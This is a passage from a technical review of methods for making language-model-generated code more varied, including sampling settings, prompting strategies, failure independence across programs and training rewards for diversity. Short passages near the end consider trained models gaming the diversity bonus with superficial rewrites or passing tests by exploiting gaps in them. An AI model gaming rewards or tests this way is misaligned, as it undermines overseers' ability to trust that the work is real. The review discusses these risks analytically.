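|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 2B | 43.9% | 43.9% | 47.0% | 48.2% |
| InCoder 6B | 32.9% | 35.3% | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| CodeGeeX 13B | 36.0% | 40.9% | 35.6% | 36.0% |

The gains are small except for CodeGeeX on HumanEval. One reason may be that the rule misses most of the difficult tokens. Only 23% to 28% of the tokens in the hardest tenth of each solution were the first in their line, and AdapT treats nearly all the others as easy. Zhu and colleagues measured only whether programs passed, so the higher scores could come from fewer mistakes rather than more distinct algorithms.

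### What temperature cannot recover

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, explain why a higher temperature often fails to widen a model's range. They separate precision, the share of a model's output that is acceptable, from recall, the share of acceptable outputs that the model covers. If $S$ is the set of acceptable texts of $L$ tokens, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $Z$ is the largest gap between two logits, they prove that

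$$\text{precision at temperature } t \;\le\; \frac{|S|}{V^L}\, e^{ZL/t}.$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential approaches 1, and the bound approaches the tiny share of all token sequences that are acceptable. A similar bound holds for recall. To estimate how few tokens are acceptable in practice, they counted the tokens that make up 90% of a strong model's probability on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. These were about 0.03% of the vocabulary, or roughly 40 of Llama 3.1's 128,000 tokens.

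The bound has little relevance at ordinary temperatures. With 0.03% of tokens acceptable at each position and a largest logit gap of 30, it rules out 100% precision only at temperatures above 3.7. Their second argument applies at lower temperatures. It concerns a model that gives some acceptable tokens too little probability at one position and spreads a little probability over all the unacceptable tokens at another. Raising the temperature corrects the first flaw but worsens the second.

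The second flaw can grow quickly. Suppose that, at temperature 1, 40 acceptable tokens are equally likely and the other 128,000 or so share 0.1% of the probability evenly. The chance of an unacceptable token rises to 1.2% at temperature 1.2 and to 64% at temperature 2. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would remove all the unacceptable tokens at temperature 1.2, but not at 2, where they hold too much of the probability.

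Verine and colleagues varied the temperature of several Llama 3.1 models from 0.2 to 2 on CodeContests. They measured precision as pass@1 and recall as the gain from pass@1 to pass@100. Lowering the temperature reduced recall, but raising it improved recall little or not at all before recall fell. They conclude that developers should train models for coverage first, then lower the temperature when they need precision.

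To test this, they trained models with a loss that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The table shows the results for the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming exercises. The last column adds precision and recall to recover pass@100.

| Training loss and temperature | pass@1 | Recall | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 | 42.0% | 36.6 | 78.6% |
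| Ordinary, 1.6 | 20% | 47 | 67% |
| Weighted towards unlikely tokens, 1 | 30.1% | 46.1 | 76.2% |

The higher temperature and the new loss both lowered pass@100, so the model solved fewer problems in a hundred attempts. Its range widened when judged by recall, but recall rose only because pass@1 fell further than pass@100 did. The paper also gives a second pair of figures for the new loss at the same settings, 21% and 50, which imply a pass@100 of 71%.

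The new loss did better on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. At temperature 0.5, it raised pass@100 from 47.8% to 51.6% and lowered pass@1 by only 0.6 points. The experiments support the claim that changing temperature alone has a limited effect, but the evidence that this loss solves the problem is mixed.

### Twenty alternatives to a default request

Prompts and sampling settings interact. In *Creative and Correct*, Blyth, Wagner and Treude (2024) started from a default in which they gave GPT-3.5 a HumanEval task and asked for ten different solutions. They then tried 20 alternatives, changing the model, the prompt or a sampling setting. They measured variety with a clone detector and the average similarity of embeddings.

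The most varied set came from a frequency penalty of 2, the highest value OpenAI allowed. The clone detector flagged 4% of pairs, but pass@1 was only 0.11. The most accurate set came from asking for three solutions at a time and discouraging tokens that were common in earlier solutions. Its pass@1 was 0.69, and the detector flagged 20% of pairs. The default was less varied than either set and less accurate than the second. Ten separate requests for one solution each, the usual independent sampling, also fell short of the best trade-offs between variety and accuracy.

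The frequency penalty probably did so much damage because it lowers a token's logit each time that token appears, and programs have to repeat many tokens. With a penalty of 2, a line break that has appeared ten times loses 20 from its logit, which divides its odds by nearly 500 million. A model writing ten programs in one response soon has to avoid line breaks, brackets and the names of its own variables. Blyth and colleagues included incorrect programs in their similarity scores, so much of the measured variety may be broken code.

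The method that produced the most accurate set is gentler. It finds the 100 most common tokens in the earlier solutions and lowers each one's logit by 7.5 times its share of those tokens' combined count. A token that makes up a tenth of that count has its logit lowered by 0.75, which roughly halves its odds. This discourages repetition between solutions without penalising repetition within a new one.

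Blyth and colleagues then switched to GPT-4 and combined this method with the frequency penalty of 2. Pass@1 was again 0.69, and this was the best trade-off they had found so far at that level of variety. Because they changed the model and the prompt together, the experiment does not show which change kept the penalty from lowering pass@1.

### Several answers in one response

Asking for several solutions at once has an advantage over sampling them independently, because the model has the earlier solutions in its context when it writes the next. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a standard prompt that requests five responses, each with its probability, and tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. A variant requests unlikely responses, each with a probability below 0.10. To get 50 responses, they send the prompt ten times rather than request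 all 50 at once, because they found that quality declines when the model has to produce too many in one call.

They explain that a model whose probability has collapsed onto its most typical response will answer a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but will answer a request for a distribution of jokes with a typical distribution, which can include less common jokes. On creative writing, the method's responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly.

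Zhang and colleagues did not include programming in their main experiments. In the closest test, they had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, then used the questions to train smaller models. The smaller models' average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% after training on questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions written in plain lists of five and to 36.1% with questions written using verbalized sampling.

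For code, the best evidence is the gain in variety that Jangra and Muresan measured for Gemma 4 31B. They did not test plain lists, so their experiment can't show whether the probabilities contributed anything. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities when asked only for all the answers and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with eight billion parameters covered 88.6% and 89.8%, respectively. Having its earlier answers in context may therefore affect a model's variety more than writing probabilities beside them.

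### Banning techniques and planning before coding

Asking for a different solution leaves the model to decide what counts as different. Denial prompting instead names something the next solution must avoid. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, describe the procedure:

1. A model solves the problem.
2. The model lists the techniques in its solution, such as recursion, a `for` loop or a hash map.
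3. The software picks one technique at random from the list, leaving out any it has already banned, and adds a ban on it to the problem.
4. The model solves the problem again under all the bans so far, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

In one experiment, GPT-4 attempted 199 of the easiest problems from Codeforces while a procedure banned one programming technique after another. Without bans, GPT-4 relied on the same common techniques as 30 human solutions to each problem. As the bans accumulated, it used less common and more sophisticated ones. The procedure found five different techniques to ban for only 97 of the problems, because it sometimes ran out of new ones.

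Lu and colleagues then gave a range of models the versions of the problems that banned certain techniques. A solution earned full credit only if it passed the tests, obeyed every ban and used a technique absent from the human solutions. GPT-4 scored highest but still fell short of what the researchers consider human-like creativity. Self-correction and tree search, which use extra computation on each answer, brought no significant improvement. In one example, GPT-4's only correct solution was the one it wrote before any bans, and a later answer looked novel because it was wrong.

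The bans are also a crude way to get a new algorithm. A programmer can satisfy a ban on `for` loops by rewriting the loop with `while`, which leaves the algorithm unchanged. A ban on hash maps is more likely to force a different algorithm, though often a slower one. When generating a set of suggestions, it would make sense to ban whole algorithms instead of language features.

PlanSearch, introduced in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), adds variety before the model writes any code. The model lists observations about the problem, builds plans from them, and then turns each plan into a program. In the password exercise, one observation might be that the three digits are independent, which suggests multiplying. Another might be that there are at most 729 passwords, which suggests listing them all. Making one plan from each of five observations and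 one from each pair would give 15 plans.

The method addresses a weakness of repeated sampling, which is that a model can keep producing similar programs that are all wrong. It explored a wider range of solutions than the methods it was compared with, and performed strongly on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP and on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. The paper reports that the diversity of the generated ideas accurately predicted how much each search method would gain, across every model and benchmark tested. This is good evidence that varied approaches help when tests can pick out a correct program, but it does not show how many different correct programs remain for a person to compare.

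### Irrelevant words that change the algorithm

Prompts can also change a model's choice of algorithm by accident. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) gave models 11 programming tasks that each have several standard solutions. They kept the task the same and added a cue, such as a role for the model, a design priority or a project name. A classifier identified the algorithm in each program from its syntax tree. The main experiment had 46,535 runs across 15 model configurations.

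Meaningful cues in the prompt had large effects. For walking through a tree, 89% of programs used recursion when the prompt stressed readability, but none did when it stressed memory. For parsing arithmetic, 70% of programs used Python's `eval`, which runs text as code and can be unsafe, when the prompt described the project as a prototype, compared with 6% when it described a job interview.

Cues with no bearing on the task, such as team names and colour themes, shifted the share of runs using a given algorithm by an average of 26 percentage points. Chance could account for some of this, because each shift is the largest difference between any two cues, usually with only five runs per cue. If the cues had no effect and a model chose each of two algorithms half the time, two groups of five runs would still differ by 25 points on average. The actual noise was smaller because most runs used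 a temperature of zero, at which models usually repeated the same algorithm. The median shift for irrelevant cues was zero.

In a larger, more convincing comparison, on a task that involved computing Fibonacci numbers, 35% of programs used the most memory-efficient standard method when the prompt had no cue. The share rose to between 68% and 84% when the prompt included an irrelevant identifier. The extra context thus made the programs more uniform even though it wasn't useful. In an editor, the surrounding code and project details might have the same effect, since all the suggestions for one request share them.

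Pass@k does not reveal these shifts. Claude Sonnet 4's programs for a HumanEval task about prime numbers all passed, but they used different algorithms. The model used the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out multiples, in all five runs that stressed performance, and tested each number by division in all five that stressed readability.

A developer could use this sensitivity to get variety by sending five requests with each priority. On that task, every set of ten would contain both algorithms, whereas ten requests with the same priority would produce only one. Narula and colleagues did not test mixed sets, but their results suggest choosing priorities a developer might have, because other cues can reduce correctness. When the prompt gave GPT-5 the role of a computer science professor, it tried an advanced matrix method for the Fibonacci task in four of five runs, and all five programs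 failed.

Naming the algorithm was more reliable. When the prompt named the matrix method, all five of GPT-5's programs used it and passed. Across 120 such requests to three models, every program passed and 118 used the requested algorithm, counting those the classifier labelled with another name for it. Jangra and Muresan had much less success when they named the less common approach to contest problems. The tasks probably explain the difference, since a well-known textbook algorithm is easier to request by name than an unusual combination of techniques.

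### Whether different programs make different mistakes

Engineers have long built critical systems from several versions of the same program, hoping that when one fails another will work. This depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested this with programs generated by 14 models at five temperatures, in four programming languages, for three problems from an online judge, a site that tests submitted programs automatically. They compared these programs with thousands written by people before language models came into common use.

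They considered pairs of programs in which the system fails only if both fail on the same test. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programs that fail test $x$. Two programs drawn at random from the same pool both fail that test with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so the average over all tests is

$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If every test is equally hard, the variance is zero and the programs fail independently. Otherwise they fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose the average program fails 10% of the tests. If every test has a 10% failure rate, both programs in a pair fail 1% of the time. If instead a fifth of the tests have a 50% failure rate and the rest have a rate of zero, both fail 5% of the time. If every program fails the same tenth of the tests, a pair does no better than a single program.

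For programs from two different pools, such as two languages, the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. When it is negative, the pair does better than it would if the programs failed independently, because each program tends to work where the other fails.

One of the three problems shows how a shared mistake arises. It gives two integers and asks about a calculation for every number between them. The tests covered every pair with a first number from 1 to 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Of these 5,000 tests, 3,725 were hard for people, whose programs failed them about 43% of the time. Exactly 3,725 pairs have a first number larger than the second, so many programmers had evidently assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs from the open models also often failed these tests, while those from the commercial models failed them only about 2.5% of the time.

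Almeida and colleagues measure the benefit of pairing as the average failure rate of one program divided by that of a pair. They recalculate this ratio as they discard the worst programs step by step, and report very large values for the most reliable pools. These values are weak evidence of diversity, because if a pool of $N$ programs contains one faulty program, and a pair can include the same program twice, the ratio is exactly $N$. The table compares several reported ratios with the number of programs in each pool that passed every test.

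| Pool | Programs with no failures | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Two-integer problem, all models | 11,503 | about 11,500 |
| Two-integer problem, models' C++ programs | 3,848 | 3,850 |
| Factorials problem, all models | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factorials problem, models' C programs | 383 | 384 |
| Factorials problem, people's C programs | 896 | 897 |

The close match suggests that only one or two faulty programs remained, so the ratios mostly reflect the number of perfect programs. Almeida and colleagues caution that a single leftover fault can dominate at this level. Comparing people with models on these figures is therefore uninformative.

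The same problem affects the most striking result for programming languages. Pairing model-written C++ programs with model-written Java programs gave a ratio of 44,378 at an average failure rate of 1 in 20,000. Pairs from a single mixed pool gave 4,790, and independent failures would give 20,000. But at that failure rate, the C++ programs failed only about 960 times in some 19 million test runs, and a single faulty program could produce that many failures. Different languages plausibly lead to different mistakes, and the human-written programs showed the same tendency, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

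The temperature results cover all the programs that passed at least one test, so they don't depend on just a few programs. On two of the three problems, the benefit of pairing grew with temperature, peaking at 3.5 and 4.7 when the temperature was 1.5. But between temperatures 0.5 and 1.5, the number of usable programs for one of these two problems fell from 3,723 to 1,964. The stronger models may have written a larger share of the remaining programs, which alone would raise the ratio.

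On the factorials problem, the ratio stayed near 1.15 at every temperature. The models failed almost all the tests there, perhaps because many programs broke the same rule about output format. Pairing two programs that both make this mistake gains nothing, even if their algorithms are completely different.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a broader set of 224 problems, 12 models and five languages. Programs from the same model were very similar. Those from different models were more distinct, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Manual inspection also found that different patterns of failure often had the same underlying cause.

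Mixing models therefore improves reliability, but by less than one would expect from the number of models. It also increased variety in Jangra and Muresan's pool of 24 models.

### Matching the method to whoever chooses

The table compares the main methods with figures for both variety and correctness. All the Vendi scores are for Gemma 4 31B and start from 4.14 at temperature 0.8.

| Method | Variety | Correctness | Extra computation | Study |
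|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.2 | Vendi score 4.58 | 0.4 points lower | None | Jangra and Muresan |
| Verbalized sampling | Vendi score 7.45 | 3.8 points lower | Fewer but longer responses | Jangra and Muresan |
| Iterative prompting | Vendi score 8.83 | 2.6 points lower | Each request includes the earlier programs | Jangra and Muresan |
| Frequency penalty of 2 | Highest of 20 alternatives | pass@1 of 0.11 | None | Blyth and colleagues |
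| Naming the algorithm | 118 of 120 as requested | All 120 passed | None | Narula and colleagues |

Iterative prompting gives the most variety for the least loss of correctness, but it is slow. The software can generate ten independent samples at the same time, whereas a chain of ten requests has to run in order. If each program has 200 tokens, the requests in the chain also contain a total of 9,000 tokens of earlier programs, more than four times the 2,000 tokens of new code. Verbalized sampling avoids most of this repetition, but its responses can reach the token limit. With the smaller Gemma 4 E4B, 2.9% of responses reached the limit of 16,384 tokens.

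The extra computation is usually worth it when a person will read only three to five suggestions, because each should be correct and different from the others. Someone who already knows the alternatives can name them and skip the search. Raising the temperature is a poor choice here because it adds little variety and leaves the reader to find the errors.

A good test suite makes variety less risky because it can discard broken programs, so a wrong program wastes only the computation used to generate and run it. Higher temperatures, AdapT and PlanSearch all make sense in that setting. Mixing models and languages also helps, provided that the tests cover the mistakes the programs share.

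Without tests, software that must return one program often chooses the most probable one. This works against every method in this section, because it favours the program the model would have written anyway. In *Can Repeated Sampling Help Smaller Language Models Outperform Larger Models*, Li (2026) compared one completion from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder with several from the 7-billion-parameter version that together took no longer to generate. In Python, the smaller model's most probable completion was closer to the real code than the larger model's completion, and in C# it was about as close. But the smaller model had often generated an even closer completion that was not selected. Similarity to the real code is an imperfect measure of correctness, since a different solution could work equally well.

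Voting on programs' outputs requires more independence among the programs than testing them does, because tests can pick out a single correct program, while a vote fails when most of the programs share the same mistake. For the tests with the larger number first, where 43% of human programs failed, both programs in a random pair fail 18% of the time. A majority vote among three programs fails 40% of the time, barely better than one program. At the commercial models' failure rate of 2.5%, a vote among three programs drawn independently from that pool would fail only about 0.2% of the time. Three programs from a single model could do much worse, because a mistake that is rare across all the models may be common in one of them.

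## Experiments with training methods that reward variety

Prompts and sampling settings don't change a model's learned probabilities, but further training can, most directly by rewarding variety. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives full credit to copies of a correct program, so Le Bronnec and colleagues added a bonus that shrinks when the programs written for the same problem resemble each other.

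### How the bonus works

They measure resemblance with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that looks for shared runs of token types and so ignores variable names and comments. If $s(y_i, y_j)$ is the similarity of two programs, from 0 to 1, the diversity of a group $Y$ of $n$ programs is one minus the average over all pairs:

$$D(Y) = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} s(y_i, y_j).$$

The group's reward is the number of programs that pass the tests plus $\lambda D(Y)$, where $D(Y)$ is the group's diversity and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. To find program $i$'s share of the bonus, the software recomputes the diversity without that program, which gives $D(Y_{-i})$. The share is $\lambda\,(D(Y) - D(Y_{-i}))$, which is negative if the group is more varied without the program.

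Suppose a model writes four programs for the password exercise. Two use the cube formula and differ only in a variable name, one lists every password, and one is wrong. The two cube programs have a similarity of 1, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. The average similarity is 1/3, so the diversity is 0.67. Removing the renamed copy would raise the diversity to 0.80, so the copy's share is $-0.13\lambda$.

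The copy also earns credit for being correct. Le Bronnec and colleagues score a passing program as 1 and a failing one as −1. A common way to turn such scores into updates is to subtract the average score of the other programs in the group, which gives these results:

| Program | Correctness part | Bonus part, λ = 4 | Total, λ = 4 | Total, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube formula | +0.67 | −0.53 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
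| Cube formula, variable renamed | +0.67 | −0.53 | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Enumeration | +0.67 | +0.53 | +1.20 | +1.47 |
| Incorrect program | −2.00 | +0.53 | −1.47 | −1.20 |

Training makes a program with a positive total more likely and one with a negative total less likely. At $\lambda = 4$, the renamed copy still becomes more likely, but the push is only a ninth as strong as that towards enumeration. At $\lambda = 6$, both cube programs become less likely even though they are correct. The incorrect program gets a bonus for being different, but its failure outweighs the bonus.

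A single program matters less in the groups of 32 that Le Bronnec and colleagues used. Rearranging their formula gives program $i$'s share as $2\lambda(\bar{s} - \bar{s}_i)/(n-2)$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity in the group and $\bar{s}_i$ is the program's average similarity to the others. With $\lambda = 6$, a program whose average similarity is 0.2 above the group's loses 0.08. When half the group passes, the correctness part for a passing program is about 1, which is much larger than that loss.

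The bonus matters most when all 32 programs pass or all 32 fail. The correctness part is then zero for every program, so under ordinary training the model would learn nothing from the group. The bonus still pushes the model away from whatever it repeats, which favours less common solutions on easy problems and makes repeated mistakes less likely on hard ones.

### Pass@k training as the comparison

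Le Bronnec and colleagues compared the bonus with correctness-only training and with two kinds of pass@k training. The simpler kind, described earlier, gives a program credit only if the group would fail without it. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, average this credit over every possible subgroup of $k$ programs. If $c$ of the $n$ programs are correct, each correct one receives

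$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

and incorrect ones receive nothing. In a group of 32 with $k = 10$, a correct program receives 0.31 if it is the only one, 0.07 if there are five and 0.008 if there are ten. With 24 or more correct programs, the credit is zero, because every subgroup of ten would contain another correct program. A copy still earns as much as a new algorithm.

Walder and Karkhanis found a trade-off on a mathematics benchmark. Training Gemma 2 9B with $k = 8$ instead of $k = 1$ raised pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% but lowered pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. They report that changing $k$ during training can improve both.

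For code, Le Bronnec and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B on MBPP and two sets of competition problems, CodeContests and TACO. They drew 200 programs for each test problem. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Its last column gives the JPlag diversity of the correct programs, from 0 (all alike) to 1.

| Test set | Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | Correct-only diversity |
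|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Correctness only | 79.1% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 0.275 |
| MBPP | Walder and Karkhanis's method | 79.3% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 0.555 |
| MBPP | JPlag bonus | 90.0% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.921 |
| CodeContests | Correctness only | 17.4% | 33.5% | 45.6% | 0.279 |
| CodeContests | Walder and Karkhanis's method | 15.0% | 32.0% | 45.6% | 0.317 |
| CodeContests | JPlag bonus | 20.3% | 35.8% | 47.7% | 0.397 |
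| TACO | Correctness only | 29.2% | 48.2% | 58.5% | 0.263 |
| TACO | Walder and Karkhanis's method | 25.5% | 51.0% | 64.7% | 0.395 |
| TACO | JPlag bonus | 30.3% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 0.623 |

The bonus gave a higher pass@10 than correctness-only training in all nine combinations of model and test set, and a higher pass@1 in seven. Walder and Karkhanis's method matched correctness-only training at pass@1 on MBPP but scored 2.4 to 6.6 points lower on the competition problems. At pass@100, it matched correctness-only training in one combination and beat it in the other eight. The simpler kind of pass@k training did worse, losing as much as 13 points of pass@1 on TACO.

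The gains from the bonus were much smaller for Olmo 3 on the competition problems. Its pass@1 changed by 0.3 points or less, and its pass@10 rose by about one point.

Correctness-only training seems to reduce variety. Compared with the models before training, it lowered JPlag diversity in 57% of 2,745 per-problem comparisons and raised it in 36%. Both kinds of pass@k training raised diversity in most comparisons, and the bonus raised it in 77%. These comparisons include failing programs, so some of the loss under correctness-only training may just come from removing errors. The figures for correct programs alone compare the trained models only with each other, not with the models they started from.

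The comparison also gives the bonus an advantage, because Le Bronnec and colleagues tried four or five values of $\lambda$ on each dataset and chose the one with the best pass@10 on validation problems, but fixed $k$ at 10 for the pass@k methods. Repeated runs support the main result at pass@10. Over five training runs of Qwen3-4B on TACO, training with the bonus averaged 46.7% and correctness-only training averaged 40.8%, with standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. At pass@1 the averages were 26.5% and 25.2%, which are too close to show a clear difference.

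Raising the temperature improved pass@100 less than training with the bonus did. For Qwen3-4B on MBPP, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 after correctness-only training increased pass@100 from 90.0% to 92.4%. The model trained with the bonus reached 99.3% at temperature 1.

### Why did correctness rise so much on MBPP?

Qwen3-4B's pass@1 on MBPP was 93.2% with the bonus and 72.4% without it, even though the bonus contains no information about which programs are correct. The bonus may help when every program in a group fails. If it pushes the model away from a repeated mistake and the model then finds a correct program, the correctness reward can reinforce that program.

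Varied programs could also pass the tests by exploiting gaps in them instead of solving the task as described, a risk Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge in their method. MBPP+, a stricter version of the benchmark, adds more tests to catch such programs. Running the trained models on it would help show whether they solve the tasks or exploit the gaps.

An experiment with other bonuses suggests that most of the gain in pass@1 does not require programs to use different algorithms. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MBPP with a bonus for programs that share few individual tokens, which a model can earn by renaming variables. Pass@1 was 86.5%, compared with 75.1% for correctness-only training in this experiment and 93.2% for the JPlag bonus. Rewarding the Vendi score of the programs' embeddings had little effect on correctness, and the Vendi score itself fell slightly, from 1.21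 to 1.19.

### Could superficial rewrites earn the bonus?

New names don't lower the similarity that JPlag measures between two programs, but useless code can. Le Bronnec and colleagues used a setting that counts only matching runs of at least five tokens. Suppose a program has nine tokens, and a copy has an unused assignment, which adds one token, inserted after the fourth. The first four tokens are then too short a run to count, so only the last five match. The similarity falls from 1 to $2 \times 5/(9+10)$, or 0.53, although both programs do the same thing.

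Le Bronnec and colleagues found that models trained with the bonus wrote programs about as long as those from the other models, which rules out heavy padding. The models could still earn the bonus with small changes, such as adding one statement or rewriting a loop as a list comprehension. In one of the paper's examples, two programs find the largest number in a mixed list. One updates a maximum in a loop and the other collects the numbers and calls `max`, and this difference is enough to lower their JPlag similarity to 0.68.

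JPlag also finds too many groups for each to be a different algorithm. Le Bronnec and colleagues linked programs with a similarity above 0.7 and computed the effective number of groups. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the correct programs formed an average of 17 effective groups after correctness-only training and 81 with the bonus, which is more than the number of useful algorithms for a short beginner exercise.

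The gains in variety were smaller on measures that training did not reward. On MBPP, the embedding-based Vendi score over all of Qwen3-8B's programs rose from 1.24 with correctness-only training to 2.71 with the bonus. On CodeContests, JPlag diversity rose from 0.370 to 0.466, but the Vendi score barely changed, from 2.37 to 2.39. Some of the variety on MBPP is clearly real. In one exercise, where the task is to determine whether any subset of a list adds up to a target, different groups built a set of reachable sums, filled in a table of true and false values, or searched recursively. Counting the algorithms with a model judge or human raters would show how much of the remaining variety is useful.

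Another safeguard is to give the bonus only to good answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* proposes a method that sets a quality threshold based on five answers from the original model and gives no diversity reward to answers below it. The method also penalizes excessive length and switching languages. It was not evaluated on programming, where passing the tests could serve as the threshold. This would stop incorrect programs from getting a bonus, but it would also remove the bonus when every program in a group fails, which is when variety may help the model find a solution.

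### A reward for passing different tests

If variety depends only on which tests a program passes, a model gets no reward for renaming variables or inserting useless code. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) represents each program's reward as a vector, a list with 1 for every test the program passes and 0 for every test it fails. The model writes three programs in one response, so it can take the earlier ones into account as it writes the later ones. The software then draws 100 random sets of weights for the tests. For each set, it takes the highest score among the three programs, and it averages these scores.

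Suppose there are two tests. If all three programs pass only the first test, the average score is 0.5. If one of them passes only the second test instead, the average rises to 0.75, because the group always contains a program that passes whichever test has more weight. If any program passes both tests, the score is 1 regardless of the other two.

Every fully correct program has the same vector, so this method rewards variety among partial solutions but not among complete ones. That suits test-time search, in which software generates many candidates and uses test results to select or improve them. But a developer who wants to compare several working algorithms has no particular reason to expect more of them from this training.

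Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 24,269 programming problems, once with their method and once with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the ordinary reward. On 279 later problems from LiveCodeBench, GRPO had the higher pass@1, but the new method overtook it as the number of attempts grew. On 32 of the hardest problems, the best of 30 attempts passed an average of 44% of the tests with the new method and 26% with GRPO.

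The researchers also used the two models in OpenEvolve, a system that repeatedly improves programs using feedback from tests. They selected 50 problems but reported only the 32 for which both runs finished, which could have affected the comparison. Over 200 rounds on those 32 problems, the GRPO model stopped improving early, while the model trained for variety kept finding new solutions, including some to problems that neither model had solved by repeated sampling.

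The experiment does not isolate the effect of the new reward, because the GRPO model wrote only one program per response. Jangra and Muresan found with iterative prompting that including earlier answers in the prompt can increase variety without any training. In a separate question-answering experiment, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a model with an ordinary reward to write several answers. Its best score in 30 attempts averaged 0.633, compared with 0.832 for their method, so the reward probably matters. They did not run that comparison on code, and they report no measure of variety for the code models.

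### Learning from many people's solutions

A model can also learn variety without a bonus, by imitating varied examples. In the Olmo 3 models, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a few other models coincided with a large loss of variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) instead used supervised fine-tuning on many people's solutions from CodeNet, a collection of contest submissions.

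They fine-tuned four small models on accepted Python programs and sampled 32 programs per problem before and after training. To compare two programs, they counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one syntax tree into the other, ignoring names, comments and layout. They then divided the average similarity among the model's programs by the average similarity among human-written ones. A ratio above 1 means the model's programs are more alike than people's. The table gives the median ratio on the same problems before and after training, and the share of all sampled programs that are syntactically valid Python.

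| Model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Parse before | Parse after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.035 | 0.971 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.740 | 0.915 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.844 | 1.003 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.637 | 0.974 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

All four ratios moved closer to 1. Gemma 3 4B is the clearest case of a repetitive model becoming more varied. Gemma 2 2B was already close to the human level, and both Qwen models started out more varied than people and became less varied.

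The Qwen results are hard to interpret because so few of the programs written before training parsed. The 4-billion-parameter model writes out its reasoning by default, so the 1,024-token limit probably cut off many of its answers before the program was complete. Before training, it produced at least two usable programs for only 986 of the 2,647 problems. The ratios describe only the programs that parsed, which may not resemble those the model would have written with a higher token limit.

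The similarity scores include every program that parses, even if it is wrong, so the greater variety in Gemma 3 4B's output could come partly from a wider range of mistakes. The share of its programs that parse also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

Skobelev and colleagues tested the models on the same problems they had trained them on. Their results therefore show that a model can learn the spread of human solutions to those problems, but not that it will be equally varied on new ones. Some of the spread is also stylistic. In one pair of accepted submissions, both programs divide one number by another, but one wraps the division in a template with three functions.

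The theory in the paper supports the general approach but promises little for whole programs. Let $C(p)$ be the average similarity of two programs drawn from the human distribution $p$, and $C(q)$ the same for the model's distribution $q$. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

A model that imitated human code perfectly would match its variety, as expected of likelihood training, but any divergence adds up over the tokens in a program. An average divergence of 0.01 per token over 100 tokens totals 1, and at that total the bound allows any difference in similarity from 0 to 1. A model can predict individual tokens well and still have the wrong amount of variety.

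### Selecting varied answers and adding noise

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine varied training examples with a way of steering the model between them. For each problem, they collect several correct solutions and choose four, one at a time, always picking the solution that adds the most token sequences and pieces of syntax tree not yet covered. Human annotators found at least three distinct solutions for 34% of the programming problems when solutions were chosen this way, compared with 25% when they were chosen at random. Counting new sequences and pieces can favour longer programs, which contain more of them.

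During training, the software adds small random numbers, or noise, to the embeddings of special tokens, which mark the structure of the model's input. It adds new noise each time it requests a program. This is meant to teach the model to associate different noise with different solutions. The training objective doesn't guarantee this, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that ignored the noise could do equally well.

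The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with a copy that had ordinary fine-tuning on randomly selected solutions. The table shows the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | PRISM | PRISM's selected solutions without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 93.3% | 95.1% | 93.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.8% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| MBPP | 89.9% | 91.0% | 91.5% |
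| MBPP+ | 82.0% | 82.3% | 81.5% |

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning are one to four problems per test set. On MBPP, the varied examples worked slightly better without the noise. NEFTune, an existing method that adds noise only during training, solved 83.4% of MBPP+, more than PRISM did.

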